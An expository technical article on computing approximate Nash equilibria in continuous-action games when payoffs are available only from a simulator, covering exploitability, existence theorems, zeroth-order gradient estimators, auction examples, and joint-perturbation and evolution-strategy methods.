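# Computing approximate Nash equilibria in continuous-action games from payoff samples alone

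## Games with continuous actions and payoffs that can only be sampled

In a continuous-action game, each player chooses from a subset of Euclidean space, such as an interval of prices or a region of a map, instead of from a finite list. Examples include firms deciding how much to produce, bidders in an auction, and guards dividing their time along a border. Analysts usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Economists have worked out equilibria by hand for games whose payoffs follow a convenient formula. Many other games have no known payoff formula, only a computer program that takes the players' actions, simulates the auction or battle, and returns one number per player, without any derivatives. Computing an approximate equilibrium from these numbers alone draws on game theory, optimisation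 and machine learning.

Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Stochastic Search Methods for Nash Equilibrium Approximation in Simulation-Based Games*, introduced the term "simulation-based games" for games whose payoffs come from a simulator. Auctions for radio spectrum and online advertising are standard examples. According to *Learning Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022), they are too complex or too expensive to specify completely, but a program can simulate them. Security is another application, and Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti (2020), in *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games*, tested their algorithms on simple models of real security problems with infinitely many strategies. Martin and Sandholm (2022), in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, add resource allocation,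 military simulations and video games, and note that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) also usually treats its environment as a black box. *DiffNash* (2026), one of the newest methods, is designed for actions with many coordinates that must also respect an overall limit, such as a fixed budget or a bounded area.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

Write $u_i(s)$ for the payoff to player $i$ under the strategy profile $s$, which lists one strategy for each player, and $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone but $i$. A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws afresh each time the game runs. Players draw independently, so when two players use the mixed strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, player $i$ expects

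$$U_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\int\!\!\int u_i(a,b)\,d\pi_1(a)\,d\pi_2(b).$$

With finitely many actions, a mixed strategy is a list of probabilities. Over a continuum of actions, it may put all its weight on two points, have a density over an interval, or be spread over a surface in a space of several dimensions. A program can store only the distributions that its chosen representation allows.

A best response is a strategy that maximises one player's payoff against fixed strategies of the others. Let $b_i(s_{-i})=\sup_{s_i}u_i(s_i,s_{-i})$ be the highest payoff player $i$ can get against $s_{-i}$. The difference $g_i(s)=b_i(s_{-i})-u_i(s)$ is how much player $i$ could gain by changing strategy alone. Searching over single actions is enough to find $b_i$, because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them.

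A profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium when every player's possible gain is at most $\varepsilon$, and a Nash equilibrium when every gain is zero. Exploitability is the sum of the gains:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(s)=\sum_i\big[b_i(s_{-i})-u_i(s)\big].$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. It is also called the Nash gap or NashConv; *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) uses NashConv to compare algorithms. A profile with exploitability $\varepsilon$ is always an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, but an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of an $n$-player game can have exploitability as high as $n\varepsilon$. Both are in units of payoff, so an exploitability of 0.01 means little without knowing how large the game's payoffs are.

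In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the current payoffs cancel out of the sum. With $u$ for the payoff to player 1, what remains is the duality gap,

$$b_1(s_2)-\inf_{t}u(s_1,t),$$

where $t$ runs over the strategies of player 2. This is the best that player 1 could get against $s_2$ minus the worst that player 2 could inflict on $s_1$.

In an auction, each bidder knows something the others do not, typically what the item is worth to it. A strategy in such a Bayesian game is a function from the player's private observation to a distribution over actions. Best response and exploitability are defined as before, except that payoffs are averaged over the unknown facts. Finding a best response then splits into separate problems, one for each observation, in which the player looks for the single best action given what it has seen.

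### The Cournot duopoly and the pursuit game

Two small games are useful for checking any method by hand. In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities and the market price falls as the total rises. Take two firms with quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 9 and payoffs

$$u_1=x_1(9-x_1-x_2),\qquad u_2=x_2(9-x_1-x_2).$$

Firm 1's payoff has slope $9-2x_1-x_2$ in its own quantity, so its best response is $(9-x_2)/2$. By symmetry, firm 2's best response is $(9-x_1)/2$. Both firms play best responses only at $(3,3)$, where each earns 9. Each would earn 10 at $(2,2)$, but that is not an equilibrium, because either firm could move alone to 3.5 and earn $3.5\times3.5=12.25$. Each could gain 2.25, so exploitability is 4.5. In general, a firm's possible gain is the square of its distance from its best response. If both firms are a distance $d$ below 3, exploitability is $4.5d^2$, so reducing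 $d$ tenfold reduces exploitability a hundredfold.

The pursuit game has no equilibrium in which each player picks a single action. Player 1 picks $x$ and player 2 picks $y$, both in $[-1,1]$, and player 2 pays player 1 $(x-y)^2$, so player 1 wants to be far away and player 2 wants to be close. Parrilo's *Polynomial games and sum of squares optimization* describes it as a game of guessing the opponent's number. At any pair of single actions, player 2 could reduce the payment to 0 by moving to $x$, and player 1 could raise it to $(1+|y|)^2$ by moving to the end of the interval farther from $y$. Exploitability is therefore $(1+|y|)^2$, so no search over pairs of single actions can bring it below 1.

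Randomising solves the game. Let player 1 choose $-1$ or $1$ with equal chance. Against this, an action $y$ costs player 2 on average

$$\tfrac12(1+y)^2+\tfrac12(1-y)^2=1+y^2,$$

which is smallest at $y=0$. When player 2 stays at 0, player 1 earns $x^2$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at both ends of the interval, so player 1 has no reason to change either. The value of the game, the average payment when both play optimally, is 1. If player 2 strayed to $y=0.2$, player 1 could collect 1.44 by always playing $-1$, player 2 could get back to 1 by returning to 0, and exploitability would be 0.44.

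The pursuit game also shows that gradients can mislead. At $x=y=0$ the slope of the payoff is zero for both players, so an algorithm with perfect gradient information could stop there. Yet this is the worst possible point for player 1, who would get a payoff of 1 by moving away in either direction.

### When an equilibrium exists

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever each player's action set is compact (for a subset of Euclidean space, closed and bounded) and each payoff is a continuous function of all the actions. The proof maps each profile of mixed strategies to the set of best responses to it. Compactness and continuity ensure that this set is nonempty, and it is convex because a mixture of best responses is also a best response. If a sequence of profiles converges and a sequence of best responses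 to them also converges, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limiting profile. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Glicksberg extended to the infinite-dimensional spaces that contain probability distributions, then gives a profile that is a best response to itself, which is an equilibrium. The proof does not provide a way to compute it.

The theorem that guarantees a pure equilibrium also requires the action sets to be convex and each payoff to be quasi-concave in the player's own action, which means that the actions yielding at least any given payoff form a convex set. When the action is a single number, the payoff can rise and then fall, but cannot fall and then rise again. The 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Solution Concepts* credit this theorem to Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg and use it to derive John Nash's 1950 theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium,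 possibly mixed, by treating the probabilities as the actions. The Cournot payoffs meet the quasi-concavity condition because they are parabolas that open downwards. In the pursuit game, player 2's payoff meets it too, but player 1's is low in the middle and high at both ends, which is enough to rule out a pure equilibrium in that game.

Continuity is a strong demand. In Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, the examples of payoffs that jump come from the centre of economics: a shop loses all its customers when its price rises a penny above its rival's, a bidder's payoff leaps as the bid becomes a winning one, and a politician's does the same at the vote that decides an election. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that mixed equilibria survive many such jumps. For compact, convex action sets and bounded payoffs they asked, in Reny's informal account, for three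 things:

- A player who replaces an action by a random one very close to it loses almost nothing, whatever the others do.
- The jumps occur only along finitely many diagonals, such as the line on which two firms charge the same price.
- The sum of all payoffs never drops suddenly at a limit point. When one player's payoff jumps down there, the others make up the loss.

The proof also shows that if one replaces each continuum of actions with finer and finer finite grids, any limit of the grid equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game, which matters for methods that discretise. The condition on small random changes suits sampling methods, because many of them work with a randomly perturbed version of the payoff.

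Maskin, in *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms*, applied a special case of the theorem to two firms where the one with the lower price takes the whole market. If the firms produce before they see each other's prices, a price tie only shifts demand between them, so total profit does not jump and an equilibrium exists. If they produce to order, a tie also affects which firm produces, and total profit can fall if the less efficient firm takes over. For firms with strictly convex costs, Maskin solved this problem by adjusting the payoffs at ties, finding an equilibrium of the adjusted game, and showing that it is also an equilibrium of the original game.

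Some condition of this sort is necessary. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe built a zero-sum game on the unit square, with discontinuous payoffs, in which the maximising player can guarantee itself at most 1/3 and the minimising player cannot hold it below 3/7. Every pair of mixed strategies then has exploitability of at least $3/7-1/3=2/21$, so the game has no $\varepsilon$-equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ below 1/21 for an algorithm to find.

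Mixed equilibria, where they exist, can have quite different shapes. The pursuit game needs a mixture of two points. In the visibility game, one of the test problems of Martin and Sandholm, two players each choose a point in $[0,1]$ and earn the distance to the next higher point, or to 1 if theirs is the highest. The equilibrium strategy has density $1/(1-x)$ from 0 to $1-1/e$, about 0.632, and zero above that. In an auction of three chopsticks to two bidders who each need a pair, one equilibrium strategy spreads bids evenly over the surface of a tetrahedron.

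### What the solver can observe

Methods for continuous games differ first of all in what they may learn about the payoffs, and a comparison between them means little unless this is the same. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, separate access to gradients, perfect or noisy, from bandit feedback, in which all players act at once and each sees only the payoff of the action it took. Simulator access lies between the two: the solver chooses every player's action and may change one player's action while holding the others fixed. For firm 1 in the Cournot game, near the point $(2,2)$, the possibilities look like this:

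| Access | What one call returns | For firm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | the slope of each player's payoff in its own action | 3 |
| Noisy gradients | the slope plus a random error that averages to zero | 3 plus an error |
| Simulator access | every player's payoff, at any profile the solver picks | 10.29 at (2.1, 2), then 9.69 at (1.9, 2) |
| Bandit feedback | the player's own payoff, at whatever profile the players chose | 10.50, if the firms played (2.1, 1.9) |

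First-order methods use gradients, and zeroth-order methods use only payoff values. Bravo and colleagues note that perfect gradients are hard to obtain, since the payoff may involve an average over an unknown probability law. Even a gradient that is easy to compute can mislead. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, the slope of a bidder's payoff with respect to its own bid in a single run is $-1$ for the winner and 0 for everyone else. Bidders that follow these slopes lower their bids or leave them unchanged, because the benefit of bidding more comes entirely from the jump from losing to winning, which the slopes don't capture.

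With simulator access, a payoff query is one run of the game at a profile the solver chooses. Two queries are enough to approximate firm 1's slope as $(10.29-9.69)/0.2=3$. In a game with $n$ players, the same procedure takes $2n$ runs, two for each player, because only one player's action may change at a time.

Under bandit feedback, a second query gives a misleading slope because the other players have moved since the first. Suppose firm 1 tries 2.1 in one round and 1.9 in the next. If firm 2 plays 1.9 and then 2.1, firm 1 earns 10.5 and then 9.5 and estimates its slope as 5. If firm 2 plays 2.1 and then 1.9, firm 1 earns 10.08 and then 9.88 and estimates its slope as 1. When firm 1 varies its quantity by $h$ either side of 2 and firm 2 varies its own by $k$ in step with it, the estimate is exactly $3-2k/h$, where 3 is the true slope. Smaller steps don't help if both firms shrink theirs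 at the same rate. The errors cancel over many rounds if firm 2's experiments are unrelated to firm 1's, but each estimate is as erratic as before. Bravo and colleagues therefore have each player estimate its gradient from a single payoff, which increases the variance.

A solver with a simulator can imitate bandit feedback by moving all the players at once and updating each one using only its own payoff. Any guarantee proved for bandit feedback therefore also holds with simulator access, at one query per round. Guarantees proved for simulator access do not always carry over to bandit feedback, because the algorithm may need to keep the rivals' actions fixed, which it cannot do in a live market where the rivals are real companies.

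Payoffs may be exact or noisy in either setting. A simulator with random events can return different payoffs for the same actions. Mixed strategies also add noise, even when the payoff function is deterministic. If player 1 in the pursuit game plays $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability and player 2 plays $0.5$, each run returns 2.25 or 0.25, and the average over many runs approaches the expected payoff of 1.25.

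### From polynomial games to black boxes

Attempts to compute equilibria over a continuum of actions are about as old as the theorems proving that equilibria exist. In 1950 Melvin Dresher, Samuel Karlin and Lloyd Shapley introduced polynomial games, in which the payoff is a polynomial in the two players' actions and each player has an optimal strategy that uses only finitely many points. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker listed a general computational technique for zero-sum games with infinitely many strategies as an open problem. Parrilo recounts that early hopes for polynomial games faded once it became clear how complicated the solutions are at high degree. In 2006 he showed that the value and the optimal strategies can be found by solving a single semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem over matrices for which efficient solvers exist. The program takes the polynomial's coefficients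 as input, so the method cannot be used when the payoff is available only from a simulator.

Vorobeychik and Wellman studied games whose payoffs come from a simulator. Their algorithm nests one simulated annealing search inside another. Simulated annealing is a random search that accepts worsening steps less and less often. The algorithm provably converges when strategies have finitely many parameters. Ten years later, Bravo and colleagues proved that players who observe only the payoffs of the actions they play (bandit feedback) reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in monotone games. These games, which include the Cournot game, are defined by an inequality on the payoff gradients.

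Later neural-network methods each had a restriction. In 2019 Nitin Kamra and colleagues trained networks that produce random actions, but they held that such networks cannot learn without gradients, so they first fitted a differentiable model of the payoffs. In 2021 Martin Bichler and colleagues trained bidding networks on payoff values alone, but their networks made one fixed bid for each valuation, which rules out mixed strategies. The same year, Zun Li and Michael Wellman reached mixed equilibria by building up a finite set of trained strategies and mixing over those. Martin and Sandholm removed all these restrictions. Their method allows any number of players, any payoffs and mixed strategies of any shape, and uses only payoff values. To their knowledge, no one had solved the problem in such general form before. They tested the method on continuous Colonel Blotto, where two players each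 divide a budget over three battlefields and no pure equilibrium exists. The same training procedure did badly with networks that could not randomise, but with networks that could, it converged to the solution that Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner had derived in 1950.

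## Estimating a payoff gradient from payoff samples

Most algorithms for continuous games repeatedly move each player's strategy a small step in the direction that raises that player's payoff, so they need a gradient. A solver that has only payoff queries must estimate the gradient by changing strategies slightly and comparing the payoffs, as in the Cournot game, where two queries gave an estimate for firm 1. The same approach works for discontinuous payoffs and for strategies with thousands of parameters, but the estimates become much noisier.

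### Smoothing the payoff

Let $f(x)$ be one player's payoff as a function of its own $d$ parameters $x$, with the other players fixed. The parameters may be the action itself or the weights of a neural network that picks the action. The smoothed payoff is the average of $f$ after a random perturbation,

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\sigma z)],$$

where $z$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation. Smoothing blurs $f$, so $f_\sigma$ has a gradient everywhere, even if $f$ jumps.

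To find that gradient, write the average as an integral over the perturbed point $y=x+\sigma z$, which has a Gaussian density $\varphi_\sigma(y-x)$ centred on $x$:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\int f(y)\,\varphi_\sigma(y-x)\,dy.$$

Now $x$ appears only in the density, which is differentiable whatever $f$ looks like. The gradient of the density with respect to $x$ is $\frac{y-x}{\sigma^2}\varphi_\sigma(y-x)$, and $y-x$ equals $\sigma z$, so

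$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+\sigma z)\,z].$$

The right-hand side contains payoffs but no derivatives of $f$, so a solver can draw $z$ at random, run the game at $x+\sigma z$ and multiply the payoff by $z/\sigma$. The average of these products over many draws approaches the gradient of the smoothed payoff, called the pseudo-gradient.

This is the single-point estimator. Two others use a second query to remove most of the noise:

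$$\text{forward difference: }\frac{f(x+\sigma z)-f(x)}{\sigma}\,z,\qquad \text{central difference: }\frac{f(x+\sigma z)-f(x-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z.$$

Both have the same average as the single-point estimator, because $z$ averages to zero and $-z$ is as likely as $z$. In the Cournot game at $(2,2)$, take $\sigma=0.1$ and, for simplicity, let $z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Firm 1 earns 10.29 at 2.1, 10 at 2 and 9.69 at 1.9, and the true gradient of its payoff at 2 is 3.

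| Estimator | Queries | Estimate if $z=+1$ | Estimate if $z=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point | 1 | 102.9 | −96.9 |
| Forward difference | 2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Central difference | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each row averages to 3, but the single-point estimates have a standard deviation of 99.9, so a solver would need to average about a million of them to get within 0.1 of the true slope. They vary this much because the single-point estimator multiplies the whole payoff of about 10 by plus or minus 10, although only the change of about 0.3 depends on the slope. Adding 1,000 to every payoff would not change the game or the difference estimates, but it would increase the standard deviation of the single-point estimates about a hundredfold.

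Players with bandit feedback cannot make a useful second query, but they can still subtract from the sampled payoff a number that does not depend on the current perturbation, such as the previous round's payoff. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) mentions this option as a way to keep the variance bounded. If firm 1 earned 9.8 last time, its two possible estimates become 4.9 and 1.1, which still average 3.

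### Spheres and coin tosses

Bravo and colleagues draw $z$ from the surface of the unit sphere instead of from a Gaussian, play $x+\delta z$ and multiply the payoff by $\frac{d}{\delta}z$. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed payoff, which is the payoff averaged over a ball of radius $\delta$ in the player's own action. In one dimension, the sphere is the two points $+1$ and $-1$, and the ball is the interval from $x-\delta$ to $x+\delta$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slope of the average payoff over this interval is the difference between the payoffs at its ends, divided by its length. The Cournot table above is thus an example of sphere sampling.

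Perturbed actions can fall outside the allowed set. For example, a firm that produces 0 cannot try $-0.1$. Bravo and colleagues avoid this by moving the action slightly towards an interior point before perturbing it. If the interior point is 4.5 and $\delta=0.1$, a firm at 0 moves to 0.1 and then tries 0 or 0.2, both allowed. The move adds a further error proportional to $\delta$.

James Spall's simultaneous-perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), from 1992, shifts every coordinate by the same amount, choosing up or down by independent coin tosses, and takes a central difference. His 1997 version needs only one measurement. With one parameter, coin tosses have less variance than Gaussian noise. In the Cournot game, a Gaussian $z$ would turn the central difference into $3z^2$, which averages 3 but varies from draw to draw, while a coin toss always gives 3.

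### How large the perturbation should be

A large perturbation size $\delta$ blurs the payoff, so the gradient estimate is wrong on average (bias), while a small one magnifies noise (variance) because the estimate divides by $\delta$. For the single-point estimate, Bravo and colleagues show that as $\delta$ shrinks, the bias falls in proportion to $\delta$ and the average squared size of the estimate grows as $1/\delta^2$.

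Difference estimators avoid this growth when payoffs are exact and smooth, but not when the simulator is noisy. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, suppose that every payoff may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$. If a solver perturbs one coordinate at a time, the errors of the two kinds of difference are at most

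$$\sqrt d\left(\frac{L\sigma}{2}+\frac{2\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{(forward)},\qquad \sqrt d\left(\frac{M\sigma^2}{6}+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)\ \text{(central)},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes and $M$ how fast the second derivatives change. Firm 1's payoff has $L=2$. With payoff errors of 0.01, the best forward step is about 0.14, which guarantees an error below 0.29. A step of 0.01 guarantees only 2.01, which is useless for a gradient of 3. The central difference has no bias at all here, because the payoff is a parabola and $M=0$, so the firm should use the widest step that its action set allows.

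A solver that controls the simulator's random numbers can also use the same ones at $x+\sigma z$ and $x-\sigma z$, which cancels part of the noise.

Bias can also move the solution. Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 in a first-price auction faces a rival who always bids 0.5. The bidder does best by bidding just above 0.5, for a profit of almost 0.3. Now smooth the payoff by shifting the bid at random by up to 0.1 either way. The smoothed payoff peaks at 0.6, the lowest bid that no such shift can take below 0.5, but bidding exactly 0.6 earns only 0.2. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, found a similar effect in simulated walking robots, where networks trained on a smoothed reward tolerated changes to their weights much better than networks trained by an ordinary policy gradient. That tolerance is useful in a robot, but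 a solver for the equilibrium of the original game has to make the perturbation small by the end.

### The cost of many parameters

If the payoff program is differentiable, one backward pass gives every partial derivative and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. With payoff queries alone, taking a central difference in each weight separately requires two queries per weight. A network with ten inputs, 64 hidden units and ten outputs, which could map a bidder's values for ten items to ten bids, has 1,354 weights, so one step for one player takes 2,708 queries.

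A single pair of queries along a random direction $z$ gives an estimate for all $d$ weights at once, but a poor one. For a smooth payoff with gradient $g$ and a small $\sigma$, the central difference estimate is about $(g\cdot z)z$, and with Gaussian directions its average squared error is $(d+1)|g|^2$. Averaging $N$ directions gives a relative error of about $\sqrt{(d+1)/N}$. With 1,354 weights, reducing the error to half the gradient's length takes about 5,400 pairs, while 1,354 pairs along the coordinate axes would give the gradient almost exactly.

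Berahas and colleagues therefore conclude that random directions have no advantage over finite differences in standard optimisation when accurate gradients are needed. A solver can instead use a rough gradient estimate from two queries at each step, but the steps then have to be about $d$ times smaller, so it needs about $d$ times as many.

The number of parameters can overstate how hard it is to estimate a gradient for a neural network. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho et al., 2017) points out that duplicating every input of a regression model doubles its parameters but makes it no harder to fit. If the payoff depends on only $k$ combinations of the weights, noise in the other directions doesn't affect the payoff, and the error that matters grows with $k$. It is hard to know $k$ beforehand for a given game.

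### Why differentiating the simulator can mislead

Having the simulator's source code, and thus its derivatives, would seem to solve the problem. In auctions it does not. Consider a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. The rival bids half its value, so its bid is uniform between 0 and 0.5. A bidder with value 0.8 who bids $b$ (at most 0.5) wins with probability $2b$ and expects

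$$(0.8-b)\,2b.$$

The slope of the expected payoff is $1.6-4b$. At a bid of 0.2 it is $+0.8$, so the bidder should bid more, and its best bid is 0.4. But in any first-price auction, the derivative of the payoff in a single run is $-1$ for a win and 0 for a loss. At a bid of 0.2 the bidder wins 40% of the time, so the sampled derivatives average $-0.4$. Following them lowers the bid to zero, because their average is negative at every positive bid below 0.2.

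Averaging fails because the derivative of an average equals the average of the derivatives only if the payoff has no jumps. Here the payoff jumps when a slightly higher bid turns a loss into a win worth 0.6. The rival's bid has density 2 at 0.2, so these jumps add $2\times0.6=1.2$ to the slope, which is the difference between the average derivative of $-0.4$ and the true slope of $+0.8$.

Comparing payoffs at two separate bids does capture the jump. Suppose the solver tries 0.3 and 0.1 against the same rival bid, and divides the difference in payoffs by 0.2:

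| Rival's bid | Probability | Derivative at 0.2 | Central difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| above 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.4 | 0.8 |

With a step of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the average is still 0.8, but it depends on the 4% of runs in which the rival's bid lies between the two trial bids. Each of these runs contributes 29.5. Near a jump, a smaller step makes these runs rarer and their contributions more extreme.

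Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, smooth the auction itself instead of the strategies. They split the item among the bidders, giving bidder $i$ the share

$$\frac{e^{b_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\lambda}}$$

and the same share of the price. For a small temperature $\lambda$ nearly everything goes to the highest bidder, but a narrow loser gets a sliver of the item, so the derivative shows that bidding more would help. An $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an equilibrium of the original up to $\varepsilon$ plus an amount proportional to $\lambda$, under regularity conditions on bids and values. The method requires access to the allocation rule, so it cannot be used on a simulator that returns only payoffs.

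Smoothing also has a problem that *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) describes for robot simulators, where contacts cause jumps. The derivative of a steep smoothed payoff has the right average in theory, but a finite sample can miss the steep part. At a temperature of 0.0001, the steep part matters only if the rival's bid is within about 0.001 of the bidder's own. This happens in 0.4% of runs, so two out of three batches of 100 runs contain no such case, and their averages are close to the misleading $-0.4$.

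A natural compromise is to use derivatives away from jumps and payoff values near them. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, found that an earlier method of detecting the jumps needed many samples and tuning for each task. Their simpler test worked better in controlled problems, but on robot control tasks they got strong results without detecting jumps, by weighting the derivative-based and value-based estimates according to their variance.

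### Perturbing every player at once

The usual method perturbs one player at a time, which for $n$ players takes $2n$ queries with central differences or $n$ with the single-point estimator. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *Joint-Perturbation Simultaneous Pseudo-Gradient*, perturb all the players together. They draw a separate $z_i$ for each player, run the game once at $x+\sigma z$, and use each player's payoff to estimate its own gradient:

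$$g_i=\frac1\sigma\,u_i(x+\sigma z)\,z_i.$$

One run is enough to estimate every player's gradient, or two with central differences, however many players there are. If the other players' perturbations are held fixed, this is the ordinary estimator for player $i$ against slightly shifted rivals. Averaging over the shifts gives the gradient of player $i$'s payoff smoothed over all the players' parameters instead of only player $i$'s, so the estimator is unbiased for that gradient. The $z_i$ have to be independent, as the coin tosses in the Cournot game below show.

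The players in Bravo and colleagues' work must follow the same pattern because they receive only bandit feedback, but a solver that controls the simulator can also evaluate the mirrored profile $x-\sigma z$.

The experiments compared the two methods on games that are slow to simulate. In a unit-demand auction, where each bidder wants only one of several items, the simulator has to solve an assignment problem. In a knapsack auction, where bidders compete for limited space, it has to solve an integer program. The experiments covered both auctions with 10 and 20 players, a sequential auction of five identical items with ten bidders, and a 20-player version of Goofspiel, in which players spend a budget on a series of prizes. Every experiment used eight trials, a perturbation size of 0.1 and networks with one hidden layer of 64 units. Exploitability was measured by training an approximate best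 response for each player, which can understate it if the training misses a profitable deviation.

In the unit-demand auctions, both methods reached about the same exploitability after a given number of steps, but the joint method took far less time, and its speed advantage grew with the number of players. It was also much faster in the other games. The solver ran the older method's separate queries in parallel on a graphics processor, so the comparison did not disadvantage that method. The gap should be larger on hardware with less parallelism.

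### When the saving survives

When all players perturb their actions at once, each player's payoff also changes with the others' perturbations, as it does under bandit feedback. If both Cournot firms are at $(2,2)$ and each tosses a coin to decide whether to move up or down by 0.1, firm 1's central difference is 1.0 when they move in the same direction and 5.0 when they move in opposite directions. Because the tosses are independent, the estimate averages to the true value of 3, but its standard deviation is 2. Perturbing the firms separately would take four runs instead of two and give exactly 3.0 for both, so in this small, noiseless game the two runs saved are not worth the lost accuracy.

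It can be real in larger or noisier games, and a short calculation shows when. Suppose each player has many parameters, payoffs are smooth and $\sigma$ is small. Separate perturbation already leaves an error that grows with the size of a player's own gradient and with the simulator's noise. Joint perturbation adds an error that grows with how strongly the rivals' parameters affect the player's payoff. For the same number of queries the joint method can average $n$ times as many estimates, so it comes out ahead if

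$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}|\nabla_j u_i|^2\;<\;|\nabla_i u_i|^2+\frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the payoff noise in one run. On the left is the average squared effect of one rival on player $i$, and on the right are the player's own gradient and the noise that joint perturbation averages out better.

Near an equilibrium in the interior of the action sets, a player's own gradient approaches zero, but the rivals' effects on its payoff usually do not. At the Cournot equilibrium $(3,3)$, the true gradient is 0, but joint central differences give $3$ or $-3$. The joint method's advantage therefore tends to shrink as the solver approaches the equilibrium, unless the simulator is noisy. Auctions are very noisy because each run draws new values for every bidder, which probably explains why Martin and Sandholm saw no penalty per step. Even in the Cournot game at $(2,2)$,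 where each firm has a single parameter and the first term on the right drops out, payoff noise with a standard deviation above about 0.28 would favor joint perturbation.

How the penalty changes with the number of players depends on the game. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses a decomposition from *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), in which the variance of a player's gradient estimate is roughly

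$$\sigma_{\text{self}}^2+(N-1)\,\sigma_{\text{others}}^2$$

for $N$ players, and confirms linear growth in a congestion game. If the second term dominates, the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy grows with $N$, which cancels the saving. But each player's influence may also fade as more join. In a Cournot market with $n$ firms and the same demand, each produces $9/(n+1)$ at equilibrium, and the variance from the rivals' coin tosses falls from 9 with two firms to about 3.5 with twenty.

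Martin and Sandholm's bound limits the size of the estimate when payoffs have no jumps, or only jumps of limited size, which rules out infinite variance. But the limit depends on the total number of parameters across all players, so it rises with each player added.

A gradient estimate can have low variance and still rarely point in a useful direction. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game where each agent chooses between two actions. As the number of agents grows, the variance of a single-sample gradient estimate falls, but the probability that the estimate points in a useful direction falls exponentially.

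In *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) independently tested joint perturbation on a two-player game in which only one player knows which target matters. In the four-stage version, it ran for 24 hours and 200 million steps and found much worse strategies than their own method did in 17 hours. This is evidence against joint perturbation as a general solver, but it gives little information about the saving, which is at most a factor of two with two players. Their method also used the game's known dynamics and a theorem that the equilibrium needs only a few distinct actions, and a payoff simulator provides neither.

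### Noise in the parameters or in the actions

When the strategy is a neural network, the solver can perturb its weights or its actions. Evolution strategies perturb the weights. In the version by Salimans and colleagues, each worker randomly changes the weights, plays a whole episode with the changed network and reports the total reward. The update sums the single-point formula above over workers, but the workers use mirrored pairs of changes and the algorithm replaces rewards with their ranks. Using ranks makes the update more stable by keeping outliers from dominating, but the update no longer estimates the exact gradient.

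The workers share random seeds, so each can reconstruct the others' perturbations and needs to send only one number. With 1,440 workers, Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games, their method matched A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but used three to ten times as much data.

Policy gradient methods add the noise to the actions instead of to the weights. The network describes a probability distribution, the player draws an action $a$ from it, and the estimate is the payoff times $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a)$, where $\theta$ are the weights. The simplest such method is REINFORCE. If the network outputs a bid $m$ and the player adds Gaussian noise, bidding $m+\sigma z$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $m$ is $z/\sigma$. The estimate with respect to $m$ is then the payoff times $z/\sigma$, which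 is the single-point estimator applied to actions. A backward pass through the player's own network turns this into a gradient with respect to the weights, and the solver can do this even if the game is a black box. For the ten-item bidder, the random search is therefore over ten bids instead of 1,354 weights.

With action noise, the solver draws fresh noise in each of a game's $T$ rounds, and Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of the policy gradient then grows almost in proportion to $T$. Weight noise avoids this growth because the solver draws it once per episode, as *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) also notes. Discounting later rewards reduces the policy gradient's variance but biases the gradient if actions have lasting effects.

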